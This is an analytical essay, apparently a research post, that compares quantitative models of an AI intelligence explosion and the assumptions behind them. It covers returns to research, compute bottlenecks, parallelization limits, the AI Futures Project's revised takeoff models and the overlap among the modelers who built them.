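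An exponent of 0.1 is extreme, because doubling the number of researchers would then speed up progress by only 7%, compared with 62% at 0.7. A commenter found that the same change adds only two years under the model's "aggressive" settings and three under his own, and the reviewer agreed that the five years applied to the best-guess settings. These are all delays in reaching full automation, so they don't measure how much longer takeoff itself would last.

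Davidson had encouraged the reviewer to publish, and replied that the review made many good points but that he disagreed with parts of it. The reviewer then accepted that investment in AI could grow even if the economy didn't, and that new talent entering the field would offset some of the duplicated effort. Other commenters objected that the penalty describes adding people, whereas an AI assistant makes each existing researcher faster. That objection is weaker if the assistants compete for the same experiments.

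Another input in Davidson's code, the gap in difficulty between automating 20% and 100% of tasks, also sets the difficulty of tasks below the 20% level. If you raise the compute needed for full automation by a factor of 1,000 but leave the requirement for 20% unchanged, the code makes the first 5% of tasks about 12 times easier to automate. In the model, investment surges once AI can do 6% of tasks, so the surge comes about two and a half years earlier. Davidson defends this by arguing that if tasks are bunched together in difficulty above the 20% level, they are probably bunched below it too.

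The same gap leads to one of his main conclusions, that for a given difficulty of human-level AI, a slower takeoff means human-level AI arrives *earlier*. This is true in the model if you change only the gap. But whatever makes takeoff slow might also make it harder for AI to replace human researchers, and changing both inputs can reverse the conclusion.

### Using the best available measurement

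Modelers are usually right to use Epoch's or METR's figures, which are often the best available. Choosing a worse number just to be different would make a model less accurate.

But what is best for each modeler can be worse for someone comparing their models, because the models then share the same error. Suppose the best measurement of some input has an error variance of 1, and an unrelated measurement has a variance of 2. If two modelers both use the best one, the average of their inputs has a variance of 1. If one of them uses the worse measurement, the variance of the average falls to (1 + 2)/4, or 0.75. The pair is more accurate, even though one model is less accurate, as long as the worse measurement's variance is below 3.

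A single modeler can get the same benefit by pooling several measurements, as Tadepalli does for efficiency. If another modeler borrows his pooled figure of 0.92, the two models will share whatever error remains in it.

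## The equations the models share, and what happens when they change

Even if every modeler measured r independently, their results would share any error in the formula they all used. Since 2025, several researchers have changed the formula, and their work shows how much the results depend on it.

Four choices recur in takeoff models:

- progress follows Jones's semi-endogenous growth equation;
- the calculation starts when AI has fully automated AI research;
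- research effort is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can do the work of a strong one;
- the compute needed for experiments never puts a ceiling on the pace of progress.

| Model | Jones's equation | Full automation at the start | Weak researchers add up to a strong one | Experiment compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in the equation |
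| Davidson and Houlden | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slows progress but sets no ceiling |
| Tadepalli | Yes | No, and automation is never complete | Only within a single task | Not in the model |
| AI Futures Model | Extended version | No, it starts from an automated coder | Not entirely, since research taste counts separately | Can stall a takeoff |

Chan and colleagues make all four choices in their 17-month calculation, although they warn that limits on compute or training data could slow progress. The AI Futures group departs furthest from this pattern.

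### Experiment compute

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes compute. During a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers would rise sharply while the compute for their experiments stayed the same. What happens then depends on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replaced research effort in Jones's equation with a combination of labour and compute. They then worked out when progress would accelerate with compute fixed:

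- If the elasticity is above 1, r must exceed 1, as in the standard model.
- If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in research must exceed 1. With a weight of one third, r would have to be above 3.
- If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that no number of researchers can raise. Progress then accelerates only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of humans would then be enough to start an explosion.

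To estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to staff. When they counted all research compute, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a 2.58% rise in compute per employee. This implies that the companies can easily substitute compute and staff for each other.

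But the largest training runs also grew much larger, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore counted only the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies still shifted their spending towards compute, as they would if staff couldn't replace experiments. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

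Both estimates are more than two standard errors from 1, on opposite sides. The answer therefore depends on what counts as an experiment, and the data can't settle that. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of frontier experiments by assumption. The frontier version also uses the size of training runs to explain a quantity calculated from the size of training runs, so its close fit (98% of the variation) is weak evidence that it is right.

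#### Cutting r by a factor of three

Ho and Whitfill took the middle case, an elasticity of exactly 1. They estimated from OpenAI's finances and staff numbers that compute spending grew by 1.3 a year on a logarithmic scale and staff by 0.85. Compute took up roughly two thirds of the research budget, and in a competitive market an input's share of spending equals its weight in producing the output. Total research effort therefore grew by about 1.15 a year:

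0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

Software efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year, which makes r roughly 0.96 while compute and labour are both growing. If compute stops growing, only labour, which makes up a third of the effort, can still rise, and the effective r falls to about 0.32.

The same cut lowers their estimates based on counting papers from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for vision. Chan and colleagues used an average of these estimates without the cut. If you divide their λ by three and change nothing else, their takeoff lengthens from 17 months to more than 23 years.

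Davidson and Houlden made an adjustment for the same reason, but multiplied r by 0.75 instead of a third. Using a third would lower their final r from 1.2 to about 0.5, or to about 0.9 if that cut also covers their separate reduction for no longer having larger hardware to explore. Either result is below the threshold. The two teams use the same structure here, so their disagreement is about how much of research is compute. Ho and Whitfill's third is better grounded because it comes from budgets, but a budget share measures the value of a little more compute today and may be a poor guide to a world with a thousand times as many researchers.

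#### Davidson's reply

Davidson had already answered the compute objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Forethought is the research organisation that published his papers with Eth and Houlden. He starts from the formula that economists use for two inputs, here with equal weights on compute K and labour L:

pace = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

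The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ). When ρ is negative, the labour term approaches zero as labour, L, grows, so the pace can't rise above 2^(−1/ρ) times its starting value. Calculating the pace for different values of L shows how much labour it takes before this limit begins to matter.

| AI labour, compared with today's researchers | Pace with elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 0.71 |
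| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 10 times | 4.9 times |
| 100,000 times | 316 times | 20 times | 5.5 times |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 times | 5.7 times |

Epoch AI argued that the elasticity in US manufacturing, about 0.7, would be low enough to end a software explosion early. Davidson replies that such estimates come from data where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas a takeoff would change it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Over longer periods economists find elasticities closer to 1, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever is plentiful, which AI researchers who think quickly might do in weeks.

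Davidson's most important argument is that if software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability, so the supposedly fixed input grows too. In Whitfill and Wu's frontier version, however, better software also makes the largest models more demanding, so the number of experiments *at the frontier* doesn't change. Davidson responds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, but software progress hasn't slowed.

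That observation is hard to reconcile with an elasticity near zero. It is weaker evidence about a takeoff, though, because total compute grew throughout those ten years, and much of the measured progress came from changes that help only at larger scale. Nobody has observed software progress continuing for years on a fixed stock of chips.

Davidson also infers the elasticity from how fast he thinks progress could become. He thinks a maximum below 10 times today's pace is implausible, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers, and a maximum below 30 times is somewhat implausible. That rules out most of the economic estimates and leaves him with an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He based his view of what abundant researchers could achieve partly on conversations with AI researchers and partly on the takeoff forecast that Lifland and Kokotajlo were then preparing for *AI 2027*. The forecast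 was reasonable to consult, but using it means that his answer on compute is not fully independent of theirs.

A commenter on the post offered a better argument against low ceilings. In a world with today's compute but only one slow researcher, an economist could use the same formula and elasticity to conclude that billions of superintelligences would make progress only a few times faster than that researcher alone. The ceiling depends on assuming that labour and compute start in balance, which would be a coincidence because compute has been growing much faster than labour.

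Davidson concludes that compute probably wouldn't block the early stages of an explosion. He says the elasticities in his range give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but the table shows a threefold difference at 1,000-fold, close to where his simulation with Houlden begins. He called an elasticity of 1 "likely a bit too high" in April 2025, but the simulation that August still used it. In the Forethought note, he gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would grow 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

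### Capability and efficiency

Treating research effort as one quantity implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so his model splits AI research into many tasks that all need doing. AI can perform some of them, humans must do the rest, and the tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

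AI can then improve in two ways. Its *capability*, in his sense, is the share of tasks it can do, and its *efficiency* is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks.

If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, and the human tasks increasingly limit the pace. Economists call this a Baumol effect. Output can't exceed the level it would reach if AI's tasks took no time.

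If only capability improves instead, AI can do more and more of the tasks, but the same compute has to cover all of them. If the chips provide as much labour as ten times the human staff, automating every task can raise research output to at most eleven times its original level. After that, the workforce doesn't grow, while ideas keep getting harder to find. An explosion therefore needs both kinds of improvement, and the slower one determines how strongly progress accelerates.

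This also removes the assumption of full automation. In the model, humans always keep some tasks, but an explosion can still happen if the human share of tasks shrinks fast enough. With Tadepalli's central elasticity, each halving of that share raises the limit on output about sixfold.

He measures both kinds of improvement as returns to research effort, with a threshold of 1 for each. Efficiency returns are the familiar r. Capability returns count how many times the limit set by human tasks doubles when research effort doubles:

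- **Efficiency:** 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Each doubling of effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the next doubling requires.
- **Capability:** 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Each doubling of effort raises the limit set by human tasks about 11-fold.

Returns to capability and efficiency both exceed 1 in 49% of his simulated draws. Only capability returns do in 37%, only efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in the other 7%. He warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, partly because the data describe AI research done by humans. He is more confident that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, since it has the lower returns in 80% of draws. At his central estimates, reducing efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough to prevent an explosion.

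Dropping two of the shared assumptions changed the result surprisingly little. Efficiency returns alone pass the threshold in 56% of draws, and adding the capability condition lowers that by only seven percentage points. Tadepalli's model keeps the original test, whether r is above 1, and adds a second that recent AI progress seems to pass, so its result still depends mostly on r.

His model also leaves out experiments, because all its compute goes to running AI researchers. If we multiply his efficiency returns by Davidson and Houlden's 0.75, about 31% of draws stay above the threshold. With Ho and Whitfill's multiplier of one third, around 1% do. Leaving out experiment compute therefore affects his 49% far more than either assumption he dropped. Another omission works in the opposite direction. In his model, an AI with better research judgement than any human counts only as a more efficient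 worker, but some forecasters expect such judgement to drive much of a takeoff.

### Limits on parallel work

In Jones's equation, λ reduces the benefit of adding researchers who work at the same time, but each doubling of their number still speeds up progress by the same factor. With a λ of 0.6, a million times as many researchers would immediately make progress about 4,000 times as fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this can't be right. If the owner of a robot factory wanted to double its productivity, no number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and try again.

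AI research has the same problem. Parts of a training run must wait for earlier parts, and a million researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating one another's plans and learn from one another's results. Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, adds a quantity to the model that he calls *parallelization technology*, meaning the tools and methods that let people or AI systems divide up research and combine the pieces. Effective research then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

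If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens, though it takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

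In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion with fixed inputs, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to establish one, because the outcome also depends on a parameter that researchers have barely studied. Trammell suggests studying it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more cheaply, and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

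Trammell doesn't predict a slow takeoff. AIs doing research can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so automation might bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. But copies of one AI share its blind spots, and Trammell thinks a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

### The time each round takes

Jones's equation is continuous, so each tiny improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. Real AI development happens in rounds, because someone has to design, train and test a system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time* and shows that it determines which kinds of explosion are possible.

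Suppose capability, A, grows at a rate equal to its square, or dA/dt = A². If A starts at 1 and grows continuously, it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the improvement instead arrives at the end of each round, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. A still grows extremely fast, but it is finite after any number of rounds.

Ord proves that capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if it grows without limit and generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into that time. An early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. In it, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then use the faster computers to double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so the total time never exceeds four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times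 can get arbitrarily close to zero. He concludes that the default picture of an explosion should be growth that is faster than exponential but has no vertical asymptote.

Few modelers took the asymptote literally, so they lose little without it. The example above still produces a 3.3-million-fold gain in five rounds, which take 15 months if each lasts three months and five years if each lasts a year.

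Generation time matters more in the final stages of a takeoff calculation. In the 17-month takeoff by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about two weeks. An improvement that requires training a new model couldn't feed back that fast unless training runs became much shorter, but better tools or instructions for an existing model could. The size of the error therefore depends on how much progress needs retraining. The AI Futures group accounts for this by including a delay for training runs.

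We can't tell from Ord's mathematics whether an explosion will happen. In a July interview with the podcast host Wiblin (2026), he said that AI improving itself probably won't start one, and stressed the "probably".

### Tasks that resist automation

Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation the modelers borrowed, has since moved to a different kind of model. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti divide the production of both goods and ideas into tasks, as Tadepalli does for AI research. They call the tasks that lag behind "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

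Jones illustrates the effect with software, which makes up about 2% of the US economy. Infinite software would make the country only about 2% richer, since everything else would still have to be done. That figure implies an elasticity of substitution of about 0.5 between software and the rest of the economy. Under the same formula, unlimited output from half of the economy would double total output, and unlimited output from 90% would raise it tenfold. Most of the gain therefore comes when automation is nearly complete. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only once the vast majority of weak links have been automated.

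Jones and Tonetti fit their model to US data. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that in their forecast AI makes output about 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, every sector improves as computer chips have, and economic growth rises to 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), thinks even that is too low and expects at least 30%, mainly from earlier automation.

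These forecasts measure economic output, so they can't be compared directly with the takeoff models. If infinite software adds 2% to GDP, an enormous jump in AI software could leave GDP growth nearly unchanged for years. But the same mechanism applies to AI research. If the research contains tasks that AI can't do for a long time, those tasks will hold back the rest, and past automation of the economy gives some reason to expect such tasks. Tadepalli's capability returns are the closest available test of this for AI research. They suggest that the weak links are disappearing quickly, but he extrapolates from tasks that took people less than a day.

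### Loops outside software

The changes so far have mostly made an explosion harder, but adding the rest of the economy can make it easier. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek treat AI as one sector in a network, where advances in one sector help research in others. Tadepalli describes the result as a feedback loop across the whole economy, in which both the speed and the extent of automation matter.

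A simple case with two sectors shows why the links matter. In this case, AI researchers work on both software and chips, and the amount of AI labour is proportional to software quality multiplied by chip quality. If each doubling of effort brings 0.7 doublings of software quality and 0.7 of chip quality, neither loop can sustain an acceleration alone. Together they bring 1.4 doublings of AI labour, so progress accelerates, as it does whenever the two returns add up to more than 1.

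*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of change. A lack of human labour, compute or data can break the loop, while higher economic output can restore it by paying for more compute and data. The paper also distinguishes an explosion, in which capability becomes infinite in finite time, from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs. Ord's argument is a reason to doubt only the explosion.

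A software r below 1 therefore rules out a *software* intelligence explosion, but not every intelligence explosion. The extra loops are slow because they depend on new chips and factories, so including them raises the chance that progress eventually accelerates more than it raises the chance that takeoff lasts only months.

### Whether the assumptions settle the conclusion

Critics of *AI 2027* have argued that its result depends much more on this sort of choice than on the numbers its forecasters debated. In an online discussion of the forecast, one commenter said "the assumptions overdetermine the conclusion". He thought testing fundamental ideas, such as the software intelligence explosion itself, would be more useful than further refining parameter ranges.

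The forecast divides the time humans alone would need for a step by the speed-up from AI. If humans would need five years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, and the coder makes progress five times as fast, the step takes a year. Readers who accept the milestones and the speed-ups will arrive at a fast takeoff whichever plausible values they pick.

Lifland conceded part of this. He said the team hadn't prioritised answering sceptics who have detailed reasons for their views, and that he sympathised with people who reject a model's framework, since he felt similarly about Epoch's GATE. But he denied that the model assumes a software explosion. A substantial share of its simulations don't contain one, and in the slowest tenth of simulations, superintelligence arrives after 2100. He said a sceptic could enter their own parameters and get a probability of an explosion below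 50%.

He is right that the model allows takeoff to fizzle, so it goes too far to say the conclusion is fixed in advance. But his reply doesn't answer the narrower complaint that varying the inputs explores only the possibilities the equations contain. Representing Trammell's limit on parallel work, for example, requires a different equation. The share of runs without an explosion measures uncertainty about the inputs, assuming the equations are right.

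Davidson and Houlden's simulation shows how much this can matter. It gives a 57% chance that three years of AI progress will happen in one, which requires software to progress six times as fast as usual. Every draw uses an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. With an elasticity of 0.71 and equal weights on the two inputs, software could progress at most 5.7 times as fast as usual, so the event could hardly ever happen. Someone who thought this alternative had a one-in-three chance of being right, and otherwise trusted the simulation, would lower the 57% to about 38%.

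Research still accelerates considerably under most of these changes. Even at an elasticity of 0.71, a thousand times as much labour makes software progress almost five times as fast, and only something like Whitfill and Wu's frontier result would eliminate the gain. But r above 1 is not enough for an explosion, because the need for experiments, tasks left to humans or limits on parallel work can each stop one. The durations are the least robust result, since changing how compute enters the equation can turn 17 months into two decades.

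## A test: one team rebuilds its own model

When different people build models with different equations, it's hard to tell whether the people or the equations explain a difference in the results. Comparing the AI Futures Project's two takeoff models comes close to separating these explanations. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published the first in April 2025, and by December they and their colleagues had replaced it with one that works quite differently.

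### The April 2025 model

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides takeoff into three steps between four milestones. The first milestone is a superhuman coder, which programs as well as a company's best engineer but 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 copies of it for each of its researchers. The second, a superhuman AI researcher, meets the same standard in all of AI research. The third, a superintelligent AI researcher, exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the company's median researcher. The fourth, superintelligence, has a similar lead over the best humans at every cognitive task.

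For each step, they divided the time that humans alone would need, with no additional compute, by the speed-up from AI, which grows exponentially from one milestone to the next. If a step needs H years of human work and the speed-up rises from m₁ to m₂, the step takes

H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁) years.

For the second step, 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln(10) comes to about 0.3 years.

| Step | Humans alone (median) | Speed-up from AI | With AI (median) |
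| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no wait at all | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

More than a century of human research therefore fits into about a year, but the uncertainty is enormous. The 80% interval for how long humans working alone would take to complete the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million.

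The speed-ups come from surveys and guesswork. Kokotajlo and Lifland used three methods to estimate the speed-up from a superhuman AI researcher, which gave 417, 26 and 24. They rejected the first because it felt too high and settled on 25, noting that the other two had "surprisingly converged". But both of these methods include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. That factor comes from a survey of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and if it is wrong, both results are wrong by the same proportion.

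The figure of 24 also starts from interviews with five AI researchers, almost certainly the same five that Davidson and Houlden used. The question and answers were the same. The researchers expected overall progress to go about 5 times as fast, and both teams doubled that to 10 for software alone. So the two forecasts also overlap in their opinion data.

### One guess about five years

Lifland told AXRP that the biggest weakness of this method was the human-only time, because it's hard to even know how to ask about it. Kokotajlo had some ideas about the early milestones, and Lifland extrapolated them to the later ones.

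The extrapolation assumes that producing an AI as good as a company's median researcher takes 10 years of research at the 2025 pace. Getting from there to the superhuman AI researcher takes humans another 5 years, which raises cumulative research from 10 years to 15, or by 0.58 doublings. The team's survey suggested that this improvement in ability would make research about 5 times as fast, an increase of 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives an r of about 4.

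The team got the 19 years in the table the same way. The second step covers twice as large a gap in ability, so it needs twice as many doublings of cumulative research. That multiplies the total by 1.5² = 2.25, from 15 years to about 34, an increase of 19 years.

If the original guess had been 10 years instead of 5, r would have been 2.3 and the second step would have taken humans 60 years. With the same AI speed-ups, that step would take about 11 months instead of less than 4. Nobody had measured the 5 years, so the r of 4 just restates that guess.

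Kokotajlo and Lifland noticed that their r was higher than Davidson's and defended the difference. They thought his efficiency data undercounted improvements that let AI do things older methods couldn't do with any amount of compute. That may be right, and it would justify a higher r, but it doesn't establish how much higher.

They also asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch about the first two steps. The forecasters accepted the same milestones but expected a slower takeoff, with medians of 0.55 years and 1 year, roughly two and three times as long as the team's own.

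The r of 4 applied to only part of the takeoff. Comparing the speed-ups in the table with the growth in cumulative research gives an r of about 2.8 for the second step and 1.6 for the third. At those values, each doubling of research speed takes between 0.64 and 0.78 times as long as the one before, which the team later summarized as 0.7. At 0.7, each doubling needs about 1.4 times as much research as the last, but the research goes twice as fast.

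### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides AI research into coding and research taste instead of using human-only time. Better coding helps a company run its experiments, but the company soon runs short of compute. Lifland recalled on AXRP that even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15-fold in the model. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so a researcher with five times the taste makes five times as much progress on the same chips. The team therefore expects a very fast takeoff, if there is one, to come mainly from taste.

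Two numbers determine whether taste alone can keep progress accelerating:

- m is how many factors of ten research effort gains, through better taste, when software becomes ten times as efficient.
- β is how many factors of ten accumulated research must grow by to make software ten times as efficient.

Progress accelerates if m is greater than β, so m/β plays the same role as r in the earlier model. The median values are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, a ratio of 0.79. To double the speed of research, accumulated research must grow by a factor of 2^(β/m), or about 2.4. Each doubling therefore needs 2.4 times as much research as the last, but research is only twice as fast, so the doubling takes 20% longer.

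The evidence behind these numbers is different too. The team based m on surveys of how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's, and on an estimate of how quickly AI moves through that human range. Nobody has measured that speed for research taste, so they looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. They set β by running the model through past years and fitting it to AI's actual progress.

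### What moved the result

At median settings, the April model has an intelligence explosion and the December model doesn't, at least from taste alone. The December model still allows for one, since successive doublings get faster in 38% of its runs, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the April model.

The team traces most of the change to the speed at which AI's taste improves. With β at its new median, m would have to be about 0.65, or 2.6 times its median, to bring back the old 0.7. The April model included no explicit assumption about this speed, but the team's guesses about human-only time and speed-ups implied a high one. When the team had to estimate the speed directly, its estimate from historical data was lower.

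This happened because the team asked a different question, which called for different evidence, not because of any new observation of AI doing research. Kokotajlo drew a similar conclusion in December, when he wrote that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about parameter values.

The team's breakdown of a related change supports the same point more precisely. Between the two models, the median-parameter date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About one of those five years came from new parameter estimates, another from slower projected growth in compute and staff, and the other three from changes to how the model works. For example, the old model had assumed, without the team realizing it, that an AI that doubled the pace of research would keep progress twice as fast forever, even as ideas got harder to find.

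Growing compute partly offsets the weaker feedback loop. Only 17% of runs have a loop as strong as the April model's, but in 38%, takeoff from the superhuman coder is at least as fast as that model's median. (The share of runs that accelerate is also 38%, but this is a coincidence.) The April model held compute fixed, so progress could slow almost to a halt once its feedback loop failed. In the December model, compute keeps growing, so a takeoff can reach superintelligence without accelerating.

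The comparison is also a reason not to treat models as copies just because they share authors. These forecasters had just become well known for a story in which takeoff lasts a year. Eight months later, they published a model that has no self-sustaining loop from research taste at Lifland's median settings. The two models aren't independent, since both rely on small surveys and the same idea of research taste, but the forecasters' earlier answer clearly didn't determine the later one.

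### From output to belief

Lifland raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within three years of an automated coder from 43% to 60%, but he raised his estimate for within one year only from 26% to 30%. So 13 of the 17 percentage points he added fall in the second and third years.

That pattern fits his main reason, which was that AI might also automate hardware and the wider economy. Those changes take longer to have an effect than better software does, so they would add little in the first few months. They matter most when taste alone doesn't cause an explosion, because they could still bring a slower takeoff to superintelligence within three years. He thought unknown mistakes in the model were more likely to make his forecast too fast than too slow, but that the speed-ups missing from the model outweighed this.

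Kokotajlo similarly took the model's results under his own settings and moved some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. He said he trusted the model less on takeoff than on the date of the automated coder. In the model, an earlier coder tends to mean a faster takeoff. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a feedback loop stronger than the April model's, compared with 17% of all runs. Kokotajlo questioned this pattern because he suspected that a late start might instead bring an extremely fast takeoff, since so many chips would have piled up by then.

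### What they have said in 2026

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable AI progress was going at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later revised this figure to 75%. They calculated that at 65%, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year and a half instead of the scenario's one year. But this calculation applies a pace measured before takeoff to takeoff itself, and it does not estimate how strong the feedback loop will be.

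Lifland told AXRP that his median for takeoff was two years, shorter than the December model's median of over three years. But he hadn't ruled out a slow takeoff, and put his 80th percentile at about ten years.

The tone changed in November, when METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as it used to be, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo saying that the intelligence explosion now seems set for 2027 and that he is "scared, sad, and angry". It also reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence behind METR's estimate.

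The group's announcement has "Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027" in its title, but it mainly forecasts dates. The speed of the takeoff that follows still depends on whether m exceeds β. Measuring today's speed-up doesn't settle that, although in the model an earlier start makes a strong feedback loop more likely.

### The model or the prior view

The adjustments plausibly bring the forecasts back towards what the forecasters believed all along. Lifland's median is two years, between the April model's one year and the December model's three or more. Kokotajlo wrote in December that he still expected basically the events of *AI 2027*, perhaps a year or two later.

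There is still a good case for adjusting. The team says that only some of the model's inputs have data behind them and that the rest are intuitive guesses, so the unadjusted output contains plenty of judgement too. If forecasters know that a model omits something and which way the omission pushes the result, ignoring it would make their forecast worse. Lifland also adjusted in both directions. In December, he forecast a faster takeoff than the model did, but moved the median date of the automated coder later, from late 2030 to mid-2032.

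His argument for that delay shows how hard such adjustments are to check. He had made a similar adjustment to the group's 2025 timelines model, moving the superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and in December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. If the group's new forecast for 2027 comes true, the unadjusted date will probably prove closer.

Judgement also enters through the inputs, where it's harder to see. In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo reduced the length of task an automated coder must handle from three years to one because, he and his colleagues explain, Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Another input sets whether each doubling of task length gets easier or harder. METR's Thomas Kwa found that changing it could move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. Lifland told AXRP that he set this input partly by writing down estimates of how hard various jumps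 in task length would be, before he knew what his answers would imply. That is a useful safeguard because he couldn't steer towards a date he already had in mind.

Nobody seems to have taken the same precaution with takeoff as a whole. If Lifland and Kokotajlo had published their expected takeoff lengths before they first ran the December model, we could see how much its output changed their views. As it is, we know only how they adjusted that output.

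## Shared authors, reviewers and funders

Takeoff models depend heavily on their modelers' judgement, so agreement among the models is weaker evidence if that judgement comes from the same few people. Author lists and acknowledgements show that much of it comes from a small group. Tadepalli calls research that applies economic growth theory to AI progress a "still-too-small literature", and a few names appear throughout it.

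### Who worked on what

Tom Davidson has the most links to this work. He built the 2023 model, co-wrote both of the 2025 papers on the software feedback loop, and is one of 22 authors on the paper by Chan and colleagues. He also commented on Tadepalli's paper, so he was involved in three of the four calculations that count as takeoff forecasts, all except the AI Futures Model.

| Person | Wrote or co-wrote | Helped with or commented on |
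| --- | --- | --- |
| Tom Davidson | 2023 model; Eth and Davidson; Davidson and Houlden; 2026 paper on linked feedback loops; Chan and colleagues | Tadepalli |
| Daniel Eth | Eth and Davidson; Chan and colleagues | |
| Thomas Houlden | Davidson and Houlden; linked feedback loops | |
| Anton Korinek | Linked feedback loops; Chan and colleagues | |
| Basil Halperin | Linked feedback loops; *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | |
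| Anson Ho | 2024 estimates of r; 2025 estimates of r with Whitfill | Chan and colleagues |
| Parker Whitfill | 2025 estimates of r; compute bottlenecks paper with Wu; *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | |
| Cheryl Wu | Compute bottlenecks; *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Chan and colleagues; Tadepalli |
| Philip Trammell | Limits on parallel research; *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Tadepalli |
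| Tom Cunningham | *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Chan and colleagues; Tadepalli |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | *AI 2027*; AI Futures Model | Summary of the 2023 model; a diagram for Davidson and Houlden |
| Tamay Besiroglu | 2024 estimates of r | Code for Davidson and Houlden |

Epoch AI built the website for Davidson's 2023 model, and Kokotajlo wrote most of the explanation of the framework in Davidson's summary. Alan Chan and Tadepalli both work at GovAI, a research centre for AI policy, and Chan commented on Tadepalli's paper. Six of the nine people Tadepalli thanks by name have written other papers in this debate, but none of the nine is an AI Futures forecaster.

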